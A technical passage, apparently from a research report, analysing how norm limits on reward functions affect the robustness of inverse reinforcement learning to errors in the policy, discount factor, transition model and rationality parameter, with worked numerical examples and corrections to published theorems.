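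If σ_min is above zero, a minimum norm on the weights w gives a minimum size for c(R), and a maximum norm gives a maximum size. If σ_min is zero, some non-zero weights produce a trivial reward, as with the 64 regions of Abbeel and Ng's grid, so a minimum norm on w does not keep the size of c(R) above zero.

Suppose there are one state and three actions, with one feature per action. The three features add up to a constant, so σ_min is zero. If we drop the third feature, the singular values are 0.58 and 1, so ‖c(R)‖ lies between 0.58 and 1 when w has length one. With β = 1, the multiplier is about 21.

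Dropping the third feature is the same as using the third action as a reference with reward zero. So a location normalisation followed by a minimum norm works, although each fails alone. This is true of every linear location normalisation that maps all trivial rewards to zero. Such a normalisation multiplies the length of c(R) by at most some constant, so a minimum length for the normalised reward also guarantees a minimum length for c(R). The location normalisation has to come first. Subtracting the second entry of (103, 101) from both entries and then scaling to length 1 gives (1, 0), but scaling before subtracting leaves only (0.014, 0).

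A positive σ_min can still be too small to be useful. Suppose an agent chooses among three routes. One feature is travel time, which is 1 hour on the first two routes and 1.02 hours on the third. The other is 1 for the scenic first route and 0 for the others. σ_min is positive because no combination of the two features is trivial except the one with zero weights. But travel time hardly distinguishes between the routes, so σ_min is only 0.014, and the multiplier for weights of length one is about 670. An agent that cares almost only about travel time will look nearly indifferent, however strongly it dislikes travelling. Measuring the third route's extra time in minutes instead of hours would raise σ_min but also change what a weight of 1 means. The observer therefore has to judge whether the resulting limit on the weights is plausible for this agent.

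Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difference between zero and nearly zero when studying experts who share a reward function but act in different environments. They ask when the inferred reward will also work in a new environment. Their set of candidate rewards is closed and bounded, so the rewards have an upper limit on size. They measure a reward by the length that remains after removing potential shaping, which is the same idea as ‖c(R)‖ for rewards that depend only on the state and action. They do not impose a lower limit because they measure success by the absolute loss of return.

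According to earlier work, two experts are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if only constant rewards are trivial in both environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a case where this yes-or-no condition holds but the inferred reward is the opposite of the true one. There are two states, and the experts receive a reward of 1 whenever they are in the second. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second environment, one action in the first state raises the chance of staying there from 25% to 25% plus x. The condition holds for every positive x, but when x is small, both experts look almost optimal for the reversed reward.

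The canonical part of the reward, which is the part that affects behaviour, explains why. In the first environment the reward is trivial. In the second, direct calculation gives the canonical part a length of about 0.64x, while the raw reward has a length of 1.41. With x = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the expert chooses the action 49.8% of the time, and an expert with the opposite reward would choose it 50.2% of the time. The expert is nearly indifferent because its actions have little effect, so an observer who sets m is also making an assumption about the environment.

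The mistake reduces the return in a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the rewarding state. A planner that maximises the reversed reward leaves whenever it can, and gets a return of 5 instead of 9.5. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that the yes-or-no condition is not enough when the observer has only a finite record of behaviour. They replace it with principal angles, which measure how far apart the trivial rewards of two environments lie. Like σ_min, these angles have to be large enough, not just nonzero.

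### Strong log-concavity

An earlier condition, strong log-concavity, also makes small errors in the behavioural model harmless. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, consider a reward function with parameters θ and an observer who chooses the parameters that make the recorded actions most likely. They assume that there is a constant κ above zero such that, for every state, action and pair of parameters,

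ln π(a | s; θ′) ≤ ln π(a | s; θ) + ∇ln π(a | s; θ) · (θ′ − θ) − (κ/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖².

(The published formula has θ − θ′ in the middle term, which must be a mistake.) In words, each log-probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature κ. The likelihood therefore has a single peak, which a small change in the data can't move far.

Let θ* be the true parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. Hong and colleagues prove that

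expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/κ) · KL.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the demonstrator's action probabilities with those the assumed model predicts for θ*, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

When the observer knows the whole policy, the proof is short and needs the condition only for the assumed model. The observer chooses θ̃ so that the model's predictions match the behaviour as closely as possible. By strong log-concavity, moving from θ̃ to θ* therefore lowers the average log-probability of the observed actions by at least (κ/2) ‖θ̃ − θ*‖². The fit at θ* is worse than a perfect fit only by KL, so it is worse than the fit at θ̃ by at most KL.

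Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque, that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds, and that they assume a unique best reward function. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with one state, we can work out what the condition means. If θ lists the raw rewards of the actions, the condition fails, because adding a constant to all rewards leaves every probability unchanged and the likelihood has no curvature in that direction. Once a location normalisation has removed the constant by making the rewards add up to zero, the curvature is at least β² times the smallest action probability. So κ can be as large as

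β² · exp(−√2βM) / A.

This is positive for every finite M but shrinks towards zero as M grows. In this case, strong log-concavity amounts to removing the trivial part and setting an upper bound. It protects against almost deterministic agents, but it doesn't require a lower bound because the theorem measures errors in Euclidean distance.

As a result, the theorem allows the inferred preference to be reversed when the true difference in reward is near zero. For example, the earlier agent's slight habit lowers the frequency of its first action from 50.5% to 49.5%. Let θ be the difference in reward, limited to values between −2 and 2, which makes κ 0.105 for β = 1. The true θ is 0.02, but the observer infers −0.02. The KL divergence is 0.0002, so the theorem allows a squared error of up to 0.0038. The actual squared error is 0.0016, which is within the bound even though the inferred preference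 is backwards. If the length of the normalised parameters were at least m, the theorem would also imply that the squared STARC distance is at most 2 · KL / (κm²).

Strong log-concavity can also fail for natural agents when there are several states. Hong and colleagues explain that it requires that an action which has become less attractive as a parameter rises not become more attractive again. Their counterexample is a 3 × 3 grid without discounting. From the central cell, going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 and when it is between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. This can happen because the best plan changes with θ, and different plans may begin with the same move. The compactness argument covers cases like this, because it only requires the policy to change continuously with the reward and to determine c(R). Hong and colleagues expect that weaker conditions than theirs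 would also be enough.

The same paper contains a negative result that does not depend on indifference. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite record of actions, there is a demonstrator whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half of the largest possible. The recorded actions are even the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take.

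One example has a single state, an action is a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ). The demonstrator prefers low numbers when θ is close to 0 and high numbers when θ is close to 1. It is Boltzmann-rational, except that if θ is below 0.001, it is a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around a = 1. The observer sees a single choice, a = 1, and infers that θ is close to 1, when it is really close to 0.

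If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, the demonstrator chooses a number in it less than once in a million decisions, so its policy is very close to the model. Hong and colleagues consider the construction adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice, since the demonstrator's bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the record. The two-sided bound wouldn't exclude this case, because the rewards for θ near 0 and θ near 1 are roughly 1 − a and a, which express equally strong but opposite preferences. The inference goes wrong because it relies on one unrepresentative choice. An observer who saw the full policy would find mostly low numbers and infer the right preference. The construction fails with a finite number of actions, because making one of them a billion times more likely would change the policy drastically unless the agent almost never took that action. An upper bound on ‖c(R)‖ can rule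 out that exception.

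## Wrong discount factors and transition models: what size limits can and cannot fix

The limits on ‖c(R)‖ protect an observer who has the policy slightly wrong, but only if the observer knows the discount γ and the transition function τ. These two determine which rewards are trivial, and therefore determine c(R). In practice the observer has to estimate both. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary considerably.

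### Why a tiny error is enough

Suppose the observer assumes a discount of γ₁, but the demonstrator's discount is γ₂. The STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards also depends on a discount, γ₃, which may equal either of the other two. Skalse and Abate prove that if every reward function is a candidate and γ₁ differs from γ₂, no behavioural model whose predictions are unchanged by potential shaping is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This requires only that the agent's action affects where it goes next in at least one state. They prove the same for a wrong transition model τ and any behavioural model whose predictions are unchanged by redistributing reward over next states. Neither transformation changes the predictions of optimality, Boltzmann-rationality or maximal causal entropy, so both results apply to all three, however small the error in the discount or transition model.

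A guarantee of 0.5 is worthless, because an observer could achieve it by ignoring the behaviour and always answering R₀.

One line of algebra explains the theorem about discounts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₃Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₃)Φ(s′).

The left side, S, is a shaping reward at discount γ₁, so it has no effect on an agent with that discount. At discount γ₃, the part in brackets also has no effect, but the rest rewards the agent for reaching states with high Φ. So S and −S produce the same behaviour at γ₁ but order policies in opposite ways at γ₃.

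If γ₁ differs from γ₃, S and −S are therefore indistinguishable under the observer's model, although they are at distance 1. If γ₁ equals γ₃, the same algebra with γ₂ in place of γ₁ gives two demonstrators who behave identically but have opposite preferences when judged at γ₃. The observer infers the same reward for both. Since their true rewards are 1 apart, the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 away from at least one of them.

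Adding a multiple of S to any reward R leaves behaviour at γ₁ unchanged, and as the multiple grows, the ordering at γ₃ approaches that of S. This does not depend on near-indifference. Skalse and Abate stress that the problem therefore affects every true reward function, not just a few unlikely ones. Limits on ‖c(R)‖ cannot help, because R and R + 1000S have the same canonical part at γ₁, so the limits either admit both or exclude both.

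### A detour through a middle state

Skalse and Abate use a three-state example to illustrate the problem. From s₀ the agent can go straight to s₂ or take a detour through s₁. Suppose the episode ends at s₂, the observer assumes γ = 0.9, and the true discount is 0.89. The true reward is 1 for entering s₁ and 0 otherwise, so the detour's return is 1 higher than the direct route's at either discount. With β = 1, the agent takes the detour 73.1% of the time.

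Shaping with Φ(s₁) = x adds 0.9x to the reward for entering s₁ and subtracts x from the reward for leaving it. The two changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.89 they leave 0.9x − 0.89x = 0.01x.

| x | Reward for entering s₁ | Reward for leaving s₁ | Value of the detour at γ = 0.9 | Value of the detour at γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | −8 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
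| −100 | −89 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| −200 | −179 | 200 | 1 | −1 |

All four rewards fit the behaviour perfectly under the observer's model. The preference reverses at the true discount only if x is below −100, which means a reward of more than 100 for leaving s₁. If every reward must lie between −10 and 10, the inferred value of the detour stays between 0.9 and 1.1.

The observer needs this upper limit on the raw reward here, even though it didn't help against small errors in the policy. But it isn't enough by itself. If the detour were worth only 0.05, a reward of 10 for leaving s₁ would still reverse the preference. The limit also becomes too loose when the mistake is large. With a true discount of 0.7, a reward of just over 5 for leaving s₁ can reverse a preference worth 1.

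A planner who keeps the wrong discount of 0.9 would choose the detour in every row of the table. This agreement holds generally for the Boltzmann-rational model because the policy determines how much worse each action is than the best one. Any reward that fits the policy exactly therefore has the same best actions under the assumed parameters as the true reward has under the true ones. The harm comes from using the inferred reward with a different discount or transition function, for example after someone corrects the original mistake.

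### Wrong transition probabilities

The calculation for a wrong τ is almost the same. Suppose the observer believes that an action leads to one outcome with probability 0.8 and to another with probability 0.2, when the true probabilities are 0.79 and 0.21. The true reward is 1 for either outcome, and the alternative action is worth 0. Adding x to the first outcome's reward and subtracting 4x from the second's changes nothing at the assumed probabilities. At the true ones it changes the action's value by

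0.79x − 0.21 · 4x = −0.05x.

The preference reverses when x exceeds 20, which makes the rewards for the two outcomes differ by more than 100. Rewards between −10 and 10 can differ by at most 20.

An outcome that the observer considers impossible can have any reward without affecting the fit. If it actually happens 1% of the time, a reward below −99 is enough to make the action look worse than the alternative.

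Skalse and Abate also give a less artificial example, a grid whose edges wrap around, where an agent can move up, down, left or right. In one version the agent always moves as intended. In the other the grid is slippery, and each action takes the agent straight ahead or to either of the two neighbouring diagonals with equal probability. They describe two reward functions that are identical on the slippery grid but opposite on the ordinary one. The following numbers have this property:

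| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 3 | −3 |
| Diagonally right | 0 | 3 |
| Straight left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally left | 0 | −3 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for the action "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" and "down". On the ordinary grid, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

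No entry here is larger than 3, so a limit of 10 would not exclude either reward. The mistake about τ is too large for the limit to prevent the reversal. Suppose instead that the grid is not slippery, moving right is worth 1, and the observer wrongly assumes a 1% chance of slipping to each side. A similar reversal would then require a reward of more than 50 for moving diagonally right, which the limit excludes. With rewards of at most 10, a reversal becomes possible once the assumed chance of slipping to each side exceeds 5%.

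### Combining an upper limit on R with a lower limit on c(R)

These examples suggest a candidate set R̂ of rewards R in which every entry has absolute value at most B and ‖c(R)‖ is at least m. On this set, the error in the inferred reward goes to zero as the error in γ or τ goes to zero. This result is an unpublished derivation for the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models.

1. The upper limit on the entries also limits the length of R, and c(R) is never longer than R. So R̂ meets both conditions of the earlier compactness result, and for every ε there is a δ for which the model is ε/δ-separating on R̂.
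2. The policy depends continuously on R, γ and τ together. Because R̂ is closed and bounded, a small enough change in γ and τ moves the policy of every reward in R̂ by at most δ.
3. The demonstrator's true decision process is then a δ-perturbation of the assumed model, so every reward in R̂ that fits the behaviour exactly is within ε of the true one.

Step 2 fails without the upper limit because a small error in the discount can then cause a large change in the policy. For example, two agents with the same enormous shaping reward can behave completely differently at discounts of 0.9 and 0.89.

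For the Boltzmann-rational model we can also calculate the size of the error. Let R₁ be the inferred reward and R₂ the true one, and let V₁(s) be the highest return available from state s under R₁ at the assumed discount γ₁. Write adv(s, a) for the difference between the value of action a and that of the best action, which the policy determines. Then the expected immediate reward under R₁ is

r₁(s, a) = adv(s, a) + V₁(s) − γ₁E[V₁(s′)]
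= adv(s, a) + {V₁(s) − γ₂E[V₁(s′)]} + (γ₂ − γ₁)E[V₁(s′)].

The part in curly brackets is shaping at the true discount γ₂, so it has no effect on c(R₁) there. The true reward R₂ equals adv(s, a) plus shaping at γ₂, up to redistribution. The two canonical parts therefore differ only because of the last term. V₁ is at most B/(1 − γ₁) in size. Let L = n√A · B, the length of the longest reward function whose entries stay within the limit. If ‖c(R₂)‖ is at least m, then

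STARC error ≤ (L/m) · |γ₁ − γ₂| / (1 − γ₁).

For a wrong transition model τ, the corresponding bound is (L/m) · t/(1 − γ), where t is the largest total change in any action's outcome probabilities. For example, if the model gives an action's two outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when the correct values are 0.79 and 0.21, the total change for that action is 0.02.

With 10 states, 4 actions and rewards between −10 and 10, L is 200. If m is 20 and γ₁ is 0.9, the multiplier is 100, so the observer must know the discount to within 0.001 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. This is a worst case, but nobody knows human discounting nearly that precisely. People may not even have a constant γ. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount per step changes with the delay, describes people better, but they leave open whether a similar theorem holds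 for it.

The size of the true reward does not appear in L. An observer who will use the inferred reward at the true discount can therefore limit the size of the algorithm's answer without assuming that the true reward is equally small. If the error is measured at the assumed discount γ₁, the true reward must be within the limit rather than the inferred one.

All of this assumes that some candidate fits the observed policy, and a wrong γ or τ can prevent that. In the three-state example, suppose the true discount is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. A demonstrator with rewards of 10 for entering s₁, 10 for leaving it and −10 for the direct route values the detour 29 above the direct route. At a discount of 0.89, rewards between −10 and 10 can produce a difference of at most 28.9, so no candidate fits the policy and the third condition of robustness fails. Skalse and Abate note that the result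 then depends on how the algorithm handles a policy that no candidate fits.

The earlier remedy, choosing the candidate with the closest policy, works here too. It again halves the tolerance, so the error in γ or τ must be correspondingly smaller.

### Restricting the form of the reward

Skalse and Abate discuss two restrictions that limit the form of the reward instead of its size. If the reward for an action does not depend on the next state, no two candidates differ by redistribution alone, so the theorem about τ no longer applies as it stands. If only one transition has a reward, potential shaping generally produces a reward outside the candidate set, which removes the basis of the theorem about γ.

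The second restriction works because a large shaping reward must have at least two large entries that cancel each other. In the three-state example, a reward of 1 for entering s₁ produces the same behaviour at γ = 0.9 as a reward of 1.11 for leaving it. At γ = 0.89, the reward for leaving makes the detour worth 0.99 instead of 1, which is harmless.

The first restriction is less effective than it looks. Skalse and Abate observe that shaping and redistribution together can still turn one reward of this form into another, by adding γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward for each action. The expectation depends on τ, so a wrong τ can still reverse a preference. Suppose an action leads to s₁ with an assumed probability of 0.8 and a true probability of 0.79, and γ is 0.9. Adding x to the reward for leaving s₁ and subtracting 0.72x from the reward for the action leaves the action's value unchanged at the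 assumed probability. At the true probability, it lowers that value by 0.009x, so an x above 111 reverses a preference worth 1, even though neither reward depends on the next state. An upper limit on the size of the reward is again needed to prevent this.

Skalse and Abate warn that any such restriction is useful only if the true reward function satisfies it and the algorithm always returns a reward that does. For example, somebody who cares about both the route and the destination does not have a single-transition reward. They add that a model may still lack robustness on the smaller set even when their theorems no longer apply. The Boltzmann-rational model can recover the exact ordering of policies despite a wrong τ only if the mistake affects each candidate's behaviour in the same way as a change in β would. A much weaker condition is enough for an observer who can accept a small error.

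### Learning from comparisons with an inexact model

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a related problem and also finds that bounded rewards keep the damage from a wrong model in proportion to the model's error. The learner infers a reward from people's comparisons of pairs of recorded trajectories. It cannot see the true states, so it estimates them from observations, using slightly wrong transition and observation models. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and the feature and weight vectors both have a maximum length.

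Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the error in the inferred weights is at most the sum of three terms. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons, N, and falls in proportion to 1/√N. The second comes from errors in the estimated states, and the third from a term they add to keep the calculation stable. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce the second and third terms. With the recommended setting, they are proportional to the square root of the bound on the average error in the estimated states, so making that bound a hundred times smaller makes them about ten times smaller.

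A wrong transition model does less damage here than in inverse reinforcement learning. People judge trajectories that have already happened, so the learner doesn't need to infer what they expected to happen next. It uses the model only to estimate which states each trajectory passed through. The proof also requires that the environment and the observations keep errors in these estimates from building up, and that people's choices follow the assumed probabilities exactly.

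The upper limit on the reward has a large effect on the constants. The first two terms contain the factor

2 + exp(2TK) + exp(−2TK),

where T is the number of steps in a trajectory and K is the largest possible reward per step. For T = 10 and K = 0.1, this factor is 9.5, but for K = 1 it is about 485 million. The cause is the same as for almost deterministic agents: near-certain choices reveal little about the size of a preference.

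Another weakness is that the high-probability bound on the state estimates does not shrink to zero with the error in the learned model, because a term proportional to 1/T remains. This term reflects slack in the proof, since a perfect model would give exactly the right estimates.

Zolnouri and Cayci measure the error by a weighted length of the difference between the true and inferred weights. Their guarantee is also absolute, and it still allows a reversal near zero because they set no lower limit on the weights.

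## What the restriction costs

Limits on the length of c(R) work by ruling out candidate reward functions, and sometimes they rule out the correct one. The observer may then do worse than with no limits.

### A wrong β no longer just changes the scale

Without limits on the size of the reward function, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any error in the inverse temperature β. If the true value is β* and the observer assumes β, the behaviour exactly fits the reward (β*/β)R, which ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward R. Skalse and Abate proved this, and their theorem holds even if β differs between reward functions, for instance because agents concentrate harder when more is at stake. The same is true of the entropy weight α in the maximal causal entropy model.

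*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used a Boltzmann-rational model to learn values from the actions of AI agents, and repeated the analysis with several settings of β. Changing β changed the scale of the learned values but not the main finding, that the gap between the agents' beliefs and actions narrows after they reason.

If the observer requires c(R) to have length 1, it can't choose the rescaled reward, which has a different length. It must instead choose the best fit among rewards of length 1, meaning the one that makes the agent's choices most likely given unlimited data. That reward may point in a different direction. The table shows this for one state and three actions, with a true reward of (1, 0, −1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0, −0.71), and an assumed β of 1.

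| True β | Agent's choice probabilities | Best fit of any length | Best fit of length 1 | STARC error at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.456, 0.320, 0.225 | (0.35, 0, −0.35) | (0.61, 0.17, −0.78) | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.576, 0.284, 0.140 | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.882, 0.106, 0.013 | (2.12, 0, −2.12) | (0.81, −0.31, −0.50) | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | (7.07, 0, −7.07) | (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) | 0.26 |

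When the true β is 3, the agent takes the first action 88% of the time, but no reward of length 1 predicts more than 63%. The closest fit therefore uses most of that length to separate the first action from the other two. It puts the gap between the first and second actions at 1.12 and the gap between the second and third at 0.19, although both are really 0.71.

The inferred reward still ranks the three actions correctly, but it misranks policies that mix them. The agent would rather take the second action for certain than gamble between the first and third, unless the gamble gives the first action at least half the time. Under the inferred reward, a 14% chance of the first action is enough to justify the gamble.

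Even without size limits, a wrong β is harmless only if the same β applies to everything the agent does. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the reward its own coefficient, which is low for features that the demonstrator paid little attention to. Behaviour then depends on the product of each feature's coefficient and weight. Suppose someone cares equally about two features but attends to the second only a fifth as much. An observer who assumes equal attention infers weights in the ratio 5 to 1. If the two features have canonical parts of equal length at right angles to each other, the STARC error is 0.29. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies β between comparisons, so that less reliable comparisons count for less.

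### Does robustness carry over to a smaller set of rewards?

The table conflicts with a claim in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. According to its Theorem 83, a model f that is ε-robust to misspecification with g on the set of all reward functions is also ε-robust on every subset R̂, unless f and g agree on R̂. Theorem 82 is the same result for observers who require exactly the right ordering of policies. Skalse and Abate stated an earlier version and concluded that restricting the rewards doesn't significantly change the problem.

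We can check the claim against the four conditions for robustness. The first two require certain pairs of reward functions to be close together, and they still hold for a subset because it contains fewer pairs. The fourth requires that f and g differ, which the theorem assumes. The third requires that f can produce every policy that g produces. According to the proof, this condition holding for all rewards "directly implies" that it holds for the subset. But shrinking the set of rewards also shrinks the set of policies that f can produce.

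The argument fails even for a subset with one member. In a problem with one state and two actions, let R̂ contain only the reward (1, −1). Let f be the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 and g the same model with β = 3. On the set of all rewards, both models can produce every probability strictly between 0 and 1 for the first action, and f is robust to misspecification with g. On R̂, f produces only the probability 0.881 and g only 0.998, so the third condition fails. Therefore f is not robust on R̂, and the first half of each theorem is false as stated.

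Adding the third condition for R̂ as an assumption repairs them. Theorem 1 and Corollary 1 in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* already include an equivalent requirement. They require g to behave like f applied to a slightly distorted reward t(R), and t(R) to lie in R̂ whenever R does. When β is wrong, t multiplies the reward by β*/β, so if all rewards in R̂ have the same length, t(R) is outside R̂.

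(The second half of Theorem 83 has a smaller problem. It extends robustness from R̂ to all rewards, with ε doubled, and allows rewards with the same policy under f to be up to 2ε apart. The proof needs them to be at most ε apart, and otherwise gives only 3ε. For the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models this distance is zero, so nothing changes.)

The third condition matters when rewards have size limits, although Skalse and Abate suggest that reasonable algorithms can often do without it. For example, if a policy never takes some action, an algorithm based on the Boltzmann-rational model will presumably infer that the action has a very low probability instead of zero. In the table, however, where size limits apply, an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit is given a policy that no candidate can produce, and it returns a reward with the wrong ordering.

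Under the corrected requirement, a restriction preserves the tolerance of a wrong β if multiplying any allowed reward by a positive number gives another allowed reward, or one that produces the same behaviour as an allowed reward. The set of rewards that depend only on the state meets this condition, as does the set of weighted sums of features with no limit on the weights. The set of all rewards above a minimum raw length also meets it, because that limit doesn't exclude any behaviour. These results follow from the definitions.

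Limiting the length of c(R) to between m and M removes all tolerance for error in β. If the agent's β* is larger than the assumed β, fitting a reward of length M requires one longer than M, and if β* is smaller, fitting a reward of length m requires one shorter than m. With only a lower limit, inference is still safe when the agent is more reliable than assumed, so it is better to guess β too low than too high. This agrees with *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), which studied demonstrations and several other kinds of feedback and found that overestimating β is particularly harmful.

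### Estimating β instead of assuming it

Most methods take β as given. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a common convention and notes that demonstrations from different experts or institutions may have different effective temperatures. It suggests learning the temperature together with the reward or calibrating it against a separate criterion. Since behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward, learning both requires fixing the size of one.

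Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, do this for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The payoffs are weighted sums of known features, with weights θ, and both players choose noisily with a temperature τ, which corresponds to 1/β. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how often each player takes each action.
2. Find the ratio θ/τ by least squares, with no limit on its length.
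3. Rescale the result to the length that θ is assumed to have. The scaling factor is the estimate of τ.

Assuming the wrong length changes the scale of both estimates but not the direction of θ. When Virk and colleagues varied the assumed length from a tenth to ten times the true value, the error in direction stayed low.

They also compared their method with one that assumes a particular temperature τ, using random games with ten actions per player and 10,000 samples. The true τ was 2 and the true θ had length 1. The Euclidean error was 0.12 for their method. For the other method it was 0.14 with the correct τ, 0.50 with τ = 1 and 1.04 with τ = 4. The last two errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Halving τ halves the estimate of θ, which alone gives an error of 0.5, and doubling τ doubles the estimate, which alone gives an error of 1. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong τ gives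 weights of the wrong size, but it provides little evidence about whether a wrong τ gives the wrong preferences.

Rescaling after the fit also solves the problem in the earlier table, since dividing each unrestricted fit by its length gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) in every row. But it brings back the problem with near-indifferent agents. If a slight habit makes the agent take the first of two actions 49.5% of the time, the unrestricted fit is a tiny reward with the wrong sign, and rescaling makes it large. The uniqueness theorem of Virk and colleagues excludes only exactly uniform behaviour, so it does not exclude this case.

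This conflict is unavoidable because robustness to small errors in the policy comes from limiting the product of β and ‖c(R)‖, while robustness to every wrong β is possible only without that limit. An observer can still be partly robust to both. If the true length is between m and M, and β may be wrong by a factor of up to k in either direction, the observer can allow candidates with lengths between m/k and kM. One of them will fit the undisturbed behaviour exactly and have the right ordering. The earlier bound on the effect of policy errors still applies, but with the wider limits. The table shows the bound for one state, three actions, an assumed β of 1, and m = M = 0.71.

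| Factor k by which β may be wrong | Allowed candidate lengths | Multiplier for policy errors | Policy error allowed for a STARC error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 11.5 | 0.0087 |
| 2 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 63 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.24 to 2.12 | 256 | 0.0004 |

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set only an upper limit on the length of the reward. Assuming the wrong inverse temperature does not harm their estimate as long as the reward, rescaled to compensate, stays within this limit. If the limit is 1 and the true reward has length 0.5, the expert's inverse temperature can be up to twice the assumed value.

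Villin and colleagues' guarantee still includes a penalty for a wrong temperature, because they score policies by reward plus an entropy bonus. Suppose the agent has reward (1, −1), and the observer assumes an inverse temperature of 1 when the true value is 2. The observer infers (2, −2), which has a STARC error of zero. A policy fitted to this reward takes the first action 98.2% of the time instead of 88.1%, and its score falls from 1.13 to 1.05. Villin and colleagues prove that the penalty grows at most with the square of the relative error in the temperature, and note that no amount of data removes it.

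### Strong preferences for agents that hardly have any

A lower limit on ‖c(R)‖ forces the observer to report a preference even when the agent has almost none. If the observer sees 100 choices by the agent that picks the first of two actions with probability 0.505, the second action is in the majority in 42% of samples, the first in 50%, and the rest are ties.

Suppose the true difference in reward between two actions is 0.02 in favour of the first, but the agent happens to choose the second 53 times and the first 47 times. With β = 1 and no limit on the size of the difference, the observer infers −0.12. The sign is wrong, but the estimate is small enough to suggest that the agent barely cares which action it takes. If every candidate must have a difference of at least 1 in either direction, the observer infers −1 instead, which has the wrong sign and is fifty times the true size.

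The limit also produces false confidence. Each choice of the second action multiplies the odds of a difference of −1 over a difference of +1 by about 2.7, and each choice of the first action divides them by the same factor. Six extra choices of the second action therefore multiply the odds by about 400. An observer who considered only these two rewards, and thought them equally likely at first, would be more than 99% sure of the wrong answer.

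For this one agent the mistake may do little harm, if β really is 1. It matters more when somebody adds up several people's rewards. Suppose ten people prefer the first action by 0.02 each and an eleventh prefers the second by 1.5, so the total favours the second action by 1.3. Suppose also that an observer infers the eleventh preference correctly, but infers each of the ten weak ones from 100 choices with a minimum difference of 1. Each of the ten then contributes +1 (for the first action) or −1 (for the second) with nearly equal probability. Almost half the time, at least six come out as +1, which is enough to outweigh the one strong preference and make the total favour the first action.

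In this example, checking how well the best candidate fits the record would have exposed the problem. Every candidate predicts that the agent takes the first action at least 73.1% or at most 26.9% of the time, and the observed count of 47 out of 100 is about 4.5 standard deviations from the nearest prediction. An observer should make this check before trusting the best candidate. The check is less useful if the record is short, because a few choices are compatible with almost any candidate.

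### Where could m and M come from?

If the true reward's size is outside the limits, the harm is the same as with a wrong β. For example, an agent with β = 1 and a reward of (2.12, 0, −2.12) acts exactly like the agent with β = 3 in the first table, and the observer makes the same error of 0.19.

A lower limit on the difference in reward adds something only if the evidence for it comes from a source other than the behaviour. With two actions, any record of behaviour that shows the rewards differ by at least 1 has already shown which action has the higher reward.

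One source is how the observer chose the demonstrator. An instructor paid to demonstrate a task probably has a preference about how it goes, whereas a shopper filmed choosing between two brands of salt may not. Another is a set of test choices with known answers, such as between a larger and a smaller sum of money. The observer can estimate β from how consistently the person chooses when the stakes are known, but still has to assume that the person is equally careful in the task and that the unknown preferences are strong enough.

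The upper limit is easier to check. If each of three actions makes up at least 1% of an agent's choices, β‖c(R)‖ is at most about 3.7. But the rarest choices are the most likely to be accidents. If the agent sometimes presses the wrong button, its preferences look weaker than they are, and an upper limit based on its behaviour can exclude the true reward.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

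An observer who can't be sure of the limits may still know which rewards are likely. Skalse and Abate's examples are simple rewards and sparse ones, which reward only a few things. Robustness on a set R̂ of likely rewards gives a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the probability that the true reward lies outside R̂.

For near-indifference, the relevant probability is the probability that c(R) is small. Suppose β = 1 and the difference in reward between two actions follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The minimum difference of 1 used above then excludes 38% of agents, which is far too many. The table gives the minimum that excludes a given share of agents, and the number of choices needed to tell an agent at that minimum from one that chooses both actions with equal probability.

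| Share of agents excluded (δ) | Minimum difference in reward | Probability of preferred action at the minimum | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1 | 0.731 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.125 | 0.531 | about 980 |
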